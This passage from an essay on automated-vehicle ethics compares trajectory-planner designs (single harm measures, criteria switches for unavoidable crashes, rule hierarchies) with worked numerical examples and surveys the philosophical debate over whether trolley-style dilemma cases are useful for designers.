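Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), they objected that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other, as they do in the example above. Conflict between principles is not a fault in itself, since most people care about both total harm and fairness. But it means that the weights decide the outcome, and the article presenting the planner leaves them to future research.

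Tolksdorf and colleagues add their own objection that the Munich planner measures risk using only the vehicle's information. Suppose an automated vehicle overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in. The vehicle calculates a low risk because it has tracked the other car throughout, but the other driver didn't know it was coming.

The Munich planner's harm formula uses each road user's own velocity change, so the claim that the planner ignores differences in severity between the two sides of a crash is wrong.

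Their own planner estimates how uncertain other drivers are about the vehicle's next move and calculates a second set of risks from that. The egoistic cost $J_e$ uses only the vehicle's view, the altruistic cost $J_a$ uses only the other road users' views, and the collective cost is the average of the two:

$$J_c=\frac{J_e+J_a}{2}$$

The researchers tested all three settings in 683 CommonRoad scenarios, made up of 547 T-junctions, 71 merges and 65 recorded scenes from a US highway. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the vehicle's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic setting did worst overall because it put the vehicle at much greater risk without consistently making other people much safer than the collective setting did.

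Taking other drivers' views into account slowed the vehicle only slightly. At the T-junctions, it covered 51.7 to 52.0 metres on average with the collective setting and 52.3 with the egoistic one. In one merge, it accelerated into a narrow gap when others could predict its path well, and slowed down for a larger gap when they could not.

A planner that minimises collective risk will score well on collective risk, so the useful finding is how little the vehicle gave up. The results are modelled risks, not injuries. The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand at three levels because models that could estimate it barely exist yet.

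### When the two designs agree

Let $E(a)$ be the total expected harm of an action $a$, and let $T(a)$ be its cost in delay, discomfort and traffic offences. A vehicle with a single measure always minimises

$$\lambda E(a)+T(a)$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on harm. A vehicle with a criteria switch minimises $E(a)$ alone once every action leads to a collision. Suppose that in such a situation the switch selects $a$ and the single measure selects $b$. Then

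$$\lambda E(b)+T(b)\le\lambda E(a)+T(a)$$

$$E(b)-E(a)\le\frac{T(a)-T(b)}{\lambda}$$

If $D$ is the largest difference in $T$ between any two actions, using the single measure adds at most $D/\lambda$ of harm. The two designs lead to the same action whenever every other action would cause over $D/\lambda$ more harm than the least harmful one.

In the earlier example of a pedestrian and a barrier, staying in the lane carried a penalty of 2 points for performance, while steering right carried 62 points for leaving the path and mounting the pavement. Suppose that a severe injury that is certain to happen carries a penalty of 1,000 points, and that hitting the barrier gives the passenger a 3% risk of severe injury. The pedestrian's risk is 26% at 40 km/h and 8% at 20 km/h, by Monfort and Mueller's formula.

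| Speed at which the car would hit the pedestrian | Cost of hitting the pedestrian | Cost of hitting the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 260 + 2 = 262 | 30 + 62 = 92 |
| 20 km/h | 80 + 2 = 82 | 30 + 62 = 92 |

At 40 km/h, both designs select the collision with the barrier. At 20 km/h, the switch still selects the barrier, but the single measure selects the pedestrian, because avoiding 60 points for path and pavement outweighs a risk of severe injury that is 5 percentage points higher. Here $D/\lambda$ is $60/1000$, so the designs can disagree only when the risks are within 6 percentage points of each other.

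A higher $\lambda$ would narrow that range, and ordinary driving gives designers a reason to choose one. Suppose a car is driving along 100 metres of parked cars, and a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead on one such drive in 100,000. At 50 km/h, the car hits the pedestrian at 32 km/h, with a 16% risk of severe injury. At 40 km/h, it stops in time but takes 1.8 seconds longer over the 100 metres. If a second of delay costs one point, the car will slow down only if

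$$\lambda\times\frac{0.16}{100{,}000}>1.8$$

which requires a $\lambda$ of more than about 1.1 million. With that weight, the two designs can disagree about the barrier only when the risks are within about 0.005 percentage points of each other. The chance of a pedestrian stepping out is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figure. Everyday risks are tiny, so a weight that is high enough to make a car careful in ordinary traffic will almost always outweigh progress and comfort when a crash is certain.

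This assumes that both designs minimise total harm. If switching modes also changes the rule, for example to the contractarian one, the designs can choose different actions for that reason too. A single measure could apply the same rule to all driving, as the Munich planner does with its term for the worst-off.

### Arguments for and against a switch

The best argument for a switch is that it guarantees the vehicle will not hit someone to save time once it has detected a dilemma situation, even if designers choose $\lambda$ badly. Evans and colleagues give a similar reason for dropping the ordinary criteria, writing that it makes no sense to consider performance when every action ends in a collision.

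A switch is also easier to audit. A regulator can read the crash rule on its own, and after a crash the vehicle's log can show when the software determined that it could not avoid a collision and which harms it compared. With a single measure, an investigator has to work out which of many terms decided the outcome, although the software could record all of them.

The main argument against a separate mode is that the vehicle's behaviour changes abruptly at a boundary it can only estimate, and the actions on either side of that boundary can differ greatly in harm. With a single measure for all decisions, the choice still changes at some point, but the two actions score equally there, so a small error in the estimate does little damage. A single measure also needs no threshold for what counts as a collision, because a crash with a probability of 60% is given 60% of the weight of a certain one.

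A rule that runs only in dilemmas is rarely used on real roads. If a dilemma arose every 10,000 hours, the illustrative figure used earlier, a car that plans once a second would make 36 million ordinary decisions for each use of the rule. Engineers can test the rule in simulation, but only on crashes they have thought of. Uber's software in Tempe had a special rule for the last second before a crash, and that rule held back braking that could have softened the impact.

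Critics also say that a switch draws designers' attention to the last second, when the vehicle's speed and distance have already limited what it can do. This objection concerns designers' priorities more than the design itself. De Moura and colleagues' software already avoids states that lead to a collision, and a vehicle with a switch can still drive carefully beforehand.

The mild switch in the Munich planner seems the best compromise. Dropping comfort and progress gives much of the guarantee, and because the risk cost stays the same, a false alarm should do little harm. A car that wrongly concludes it has no valid path will still look for the path with the least risk, which will often mean slowing down.

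Designers should be more careful about dropping penalties for traffic offences. Part of the penalty for mounting the pavement covers the risk to people the sensors have missed, so that part should stay in the calculation unless the harm estimate already includes this risk.

### Valence weights in normal driving

The AVEthics researchers have moved part of the way towards a single measure. In the 2023 chapter, Evans and colleagues argue that limits on the risk to other people are necessary in every situation, and they put valence weights into the ordinary reward:

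$$R=\begin{cases}s_{perf}+s_{traf}+\sum_i w_i\,s_{prox,i}&\text{without a collision}\\w_i\,c_{col}&\text{in a collision with road user } i\end{cases}$$

The weight $w_i$ depends on how the valence of road user $i$ compares with that of the vehicle's passengers. The designers would first fit these weights using selected dilemmas. They could then fit the remaining parameters to recordings of real driving, without letting the recordings override the ethical weights.

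Hitting a pedestrian can now carry a larger penalty than hitting a car, but the penalty still does not depend on speed. If $c_{col}$ is −1,000 and a pedestrian's weight is 1.5, the penalty for hitting the pedestrian is 1,500 points at both 5 km/h and 50 km/h. The software therefore still needs the criteria switch to distinguish a mild crash from a deadly one, and the chapter keeps it. If the designers replaced $c_{col}$ with expected harm, the software would mostly not need the switch.

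The change also weakens the chapter's distinction between dilemmas and normal driving. Evans and colleagues write that a vehicle in normal driving can satisfy everyone's claim to safety. But claims sometimes conflict there too, and the weights matter when they do. For example, a car that gives a cyclist more room may have to pass closer to an oncoming van.

### Strict hierarchies of rules

A third design ranks rules instead of adding up penalties. Andrea Censi and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy proposed a version called "rulebooks" in 2019. Every path gets a score for how badly it breaks each rule. In the simplest version, the software keeps the paths with the best score on the top rule, compares those on the second rule, and continues down the list until one path is left.

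A vehicle that follows a strict hierarchy of rules doesn't need to switch criteria when a collision becomes unavoidable. If the top rule is to avoid harming people, then in normal traffic many paths score zero on it, and the vehicle chooses between them using lower rules about traffic law and progress. When every path ends in a collision, the vehicle uses the top rule to choose the least harmful one. In the example at 20 km/h, it would hit the barrier. A strict hierarchy gives the same result as a single measure with an unlimited $\lambda$.

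Real paths never have exactly zero risk, and driving more slowly usually lowers the risk a little. Under a strict hierarchy, any reduction in risk outweighs any delay, so a car that could cut the risk of a severe injury from 11 in a billion to 10 in a billion by driving at walking pace would have to do so. Designers can avoid this by treating all risks below some tolerance as zero, but that brings back a boundary. With a tolerance of one in a million, a path with a risk of 0.9 in a million would count as having zero risk and one with 1.1 in a million would not, although they are almost equally safe. The Munich planner's maximum acceptable risk is a rule of this kind that takes priority over a weighted sum.

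Hierarchies work best for prohibitions. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that a vehicle should not swerve to avoid someone in its path unless it can do so without putting others at risk, even if diverting the trolley is right in the standard case. A rulebook could put that ban at the top, making braking in the lane the default. The ban would have the same weakness as the strict duty-of-care view, because it forbids a tiny risk to one person as firmly as a large one.

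### Do dilemma cases mislead designers?

Some critics think the debate about crash choices is a distraction. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, say accident scenarios have dominated public and academic discussion. Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, see the best-known survey on the subject as an obstacle to the technology.

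Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, doubts that trolley cases could happen, because they require a crash to be unavoidable while the vehicle still has enough control to choose whom it harms. A vehicle whose systems have failed probably cannot choose. A working vehicle travelling slowly can choose, but the harms will be unequal, since a pedestrian might die where a passenger would only be hurt. At a speed that would certainly kill the passenger, the vehicle probably has too little control to choose.

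This is a good argument against the textbook case, in which someone dies whatever the vehicle does. It is much weaker against dilemma situations in general, where the harms need not be equal. The choice between the pedestrian and the barrier is one of Himmelreich's slow cases, and the vehicle still needs a way to choose. Himmelreich also rejects the common argument that such cases are too rare to matter. They will occur over enough driving, and the software will respond to them in some way.

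*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) replies that trolley cases would be useful even if they never happened. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles have no size, which is true of no real gas, yet it helps predict how real gases behave. Similarly, an artificial case can isolate one feature of an action to test whether it matters morally.

In Keeling's example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated vehicle could brake and let the crash happen, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person and saving the crowd. If only the amount of harm mattered, the vehicle would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, which suggests a moral difference between causing harm and allowing it.

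The example also shows a trade-off in planners that use a single measure. Tolksdorf and colleagues assume that the vehicle's movements do not affect the risk of a crash between other road users, so their software leaves that risk out. Nothing in its calculation would favor ramming the motorcyclist, but it would also not count the danger of forcing two other cars into each other. If designers added those risks to the total, the software could then favor ramming the motorcyclist.

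Another dispute is about uncertainty. Nyholm and Smids, whom Keeling quotes, call reasoning about risks "categorically different" from reasoning about known outcomes. Himmelreich adds that a vehicle's predictions are uncertain, both about whether a crash is unavoidable and about what each action would lead to. Keeling answers that a planner needs a standard for what counts as a bad outcome before it can weight outcomes by probability, and that trolley cases help set that standard. This seems right, but trolley cases cannot show how to compare a small risk to many people with a large risk to one, a comparison that a vehicle makes constantly.

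Roff's *The folly of trolleys* (Brookings Institution, 2018) bases a similar objection on how the software works. A vehicle makes a long series of decisions with incomplete information, rather than one isolated choice with known results. To teach it what to do in a trolley case, engineers would have to know the right answer beforehand and train it on hundreds or thousands of variations. Roff concludes that people should examine the rewards engineers choose.

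However, the mathematics does not rule out dilemmas. De Moura and colleagues' planner also makes a series of decisions, but it can reach a state in which every action ends in a collision. Its choice there depends on its reward, so a dilemma case is one way to examine the reward, as Roff recommends.

Keeling concedes more on design. Himmelreich points out that engineers increasingly use neural networks, which contain no explicit rules. Keeling accepts this as a decisive objection to using trolley cases as inputs to crash algorithms like Leben's. He thinks philosophers should instead explain what matters in a crash, and engineers should account for that in the system's design.

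Himmelreich also argues that trolley cases call for a moral answer, but society needs a political one, a compromise among people who disagree. Keeling replies that laws against theft and murder rest partly on moral arguments and still have broad support. Both can be right, since a crash rule can need both public acceptance and a moral justification.

Goodall argues that trolley cases are useful for stress-testing a rule, as the two motorcyclists were, but that critics who find them unrealistic should not conclude that driving raises no ethical questions. Goodall describes a patent for a car that, when between a lorry and a small car, moves away from the lorry and towards the small car. Each shift is tiny and may reduce the total risk. Over millions of miles, though, the shifts would move some crashes from lorry drivers to people in small cars, who never agreed to it.

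Himmelreich proposes studying ordinary situations, such as a left turn or a crossing with a poor view, instead of trolley cases. A software setting affects more people than one driver's habit because it applies at every crossing that a whole fleet approaches. Copying human drivers would not be neutral, because research has found that whether they give way varies with the pedestrian's race and age.

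The law can distort these settings too. In the United States, compensation for a death depends partly on the income the victim's dependants have lost. A manufacturer that wanted to keep its expected payouts constant would therefore have a reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. Testing a car on dilemmas might never reveal this, because the car could treat everyone equally once a crash was unavoidable and still approach crossings faster where people earn less.
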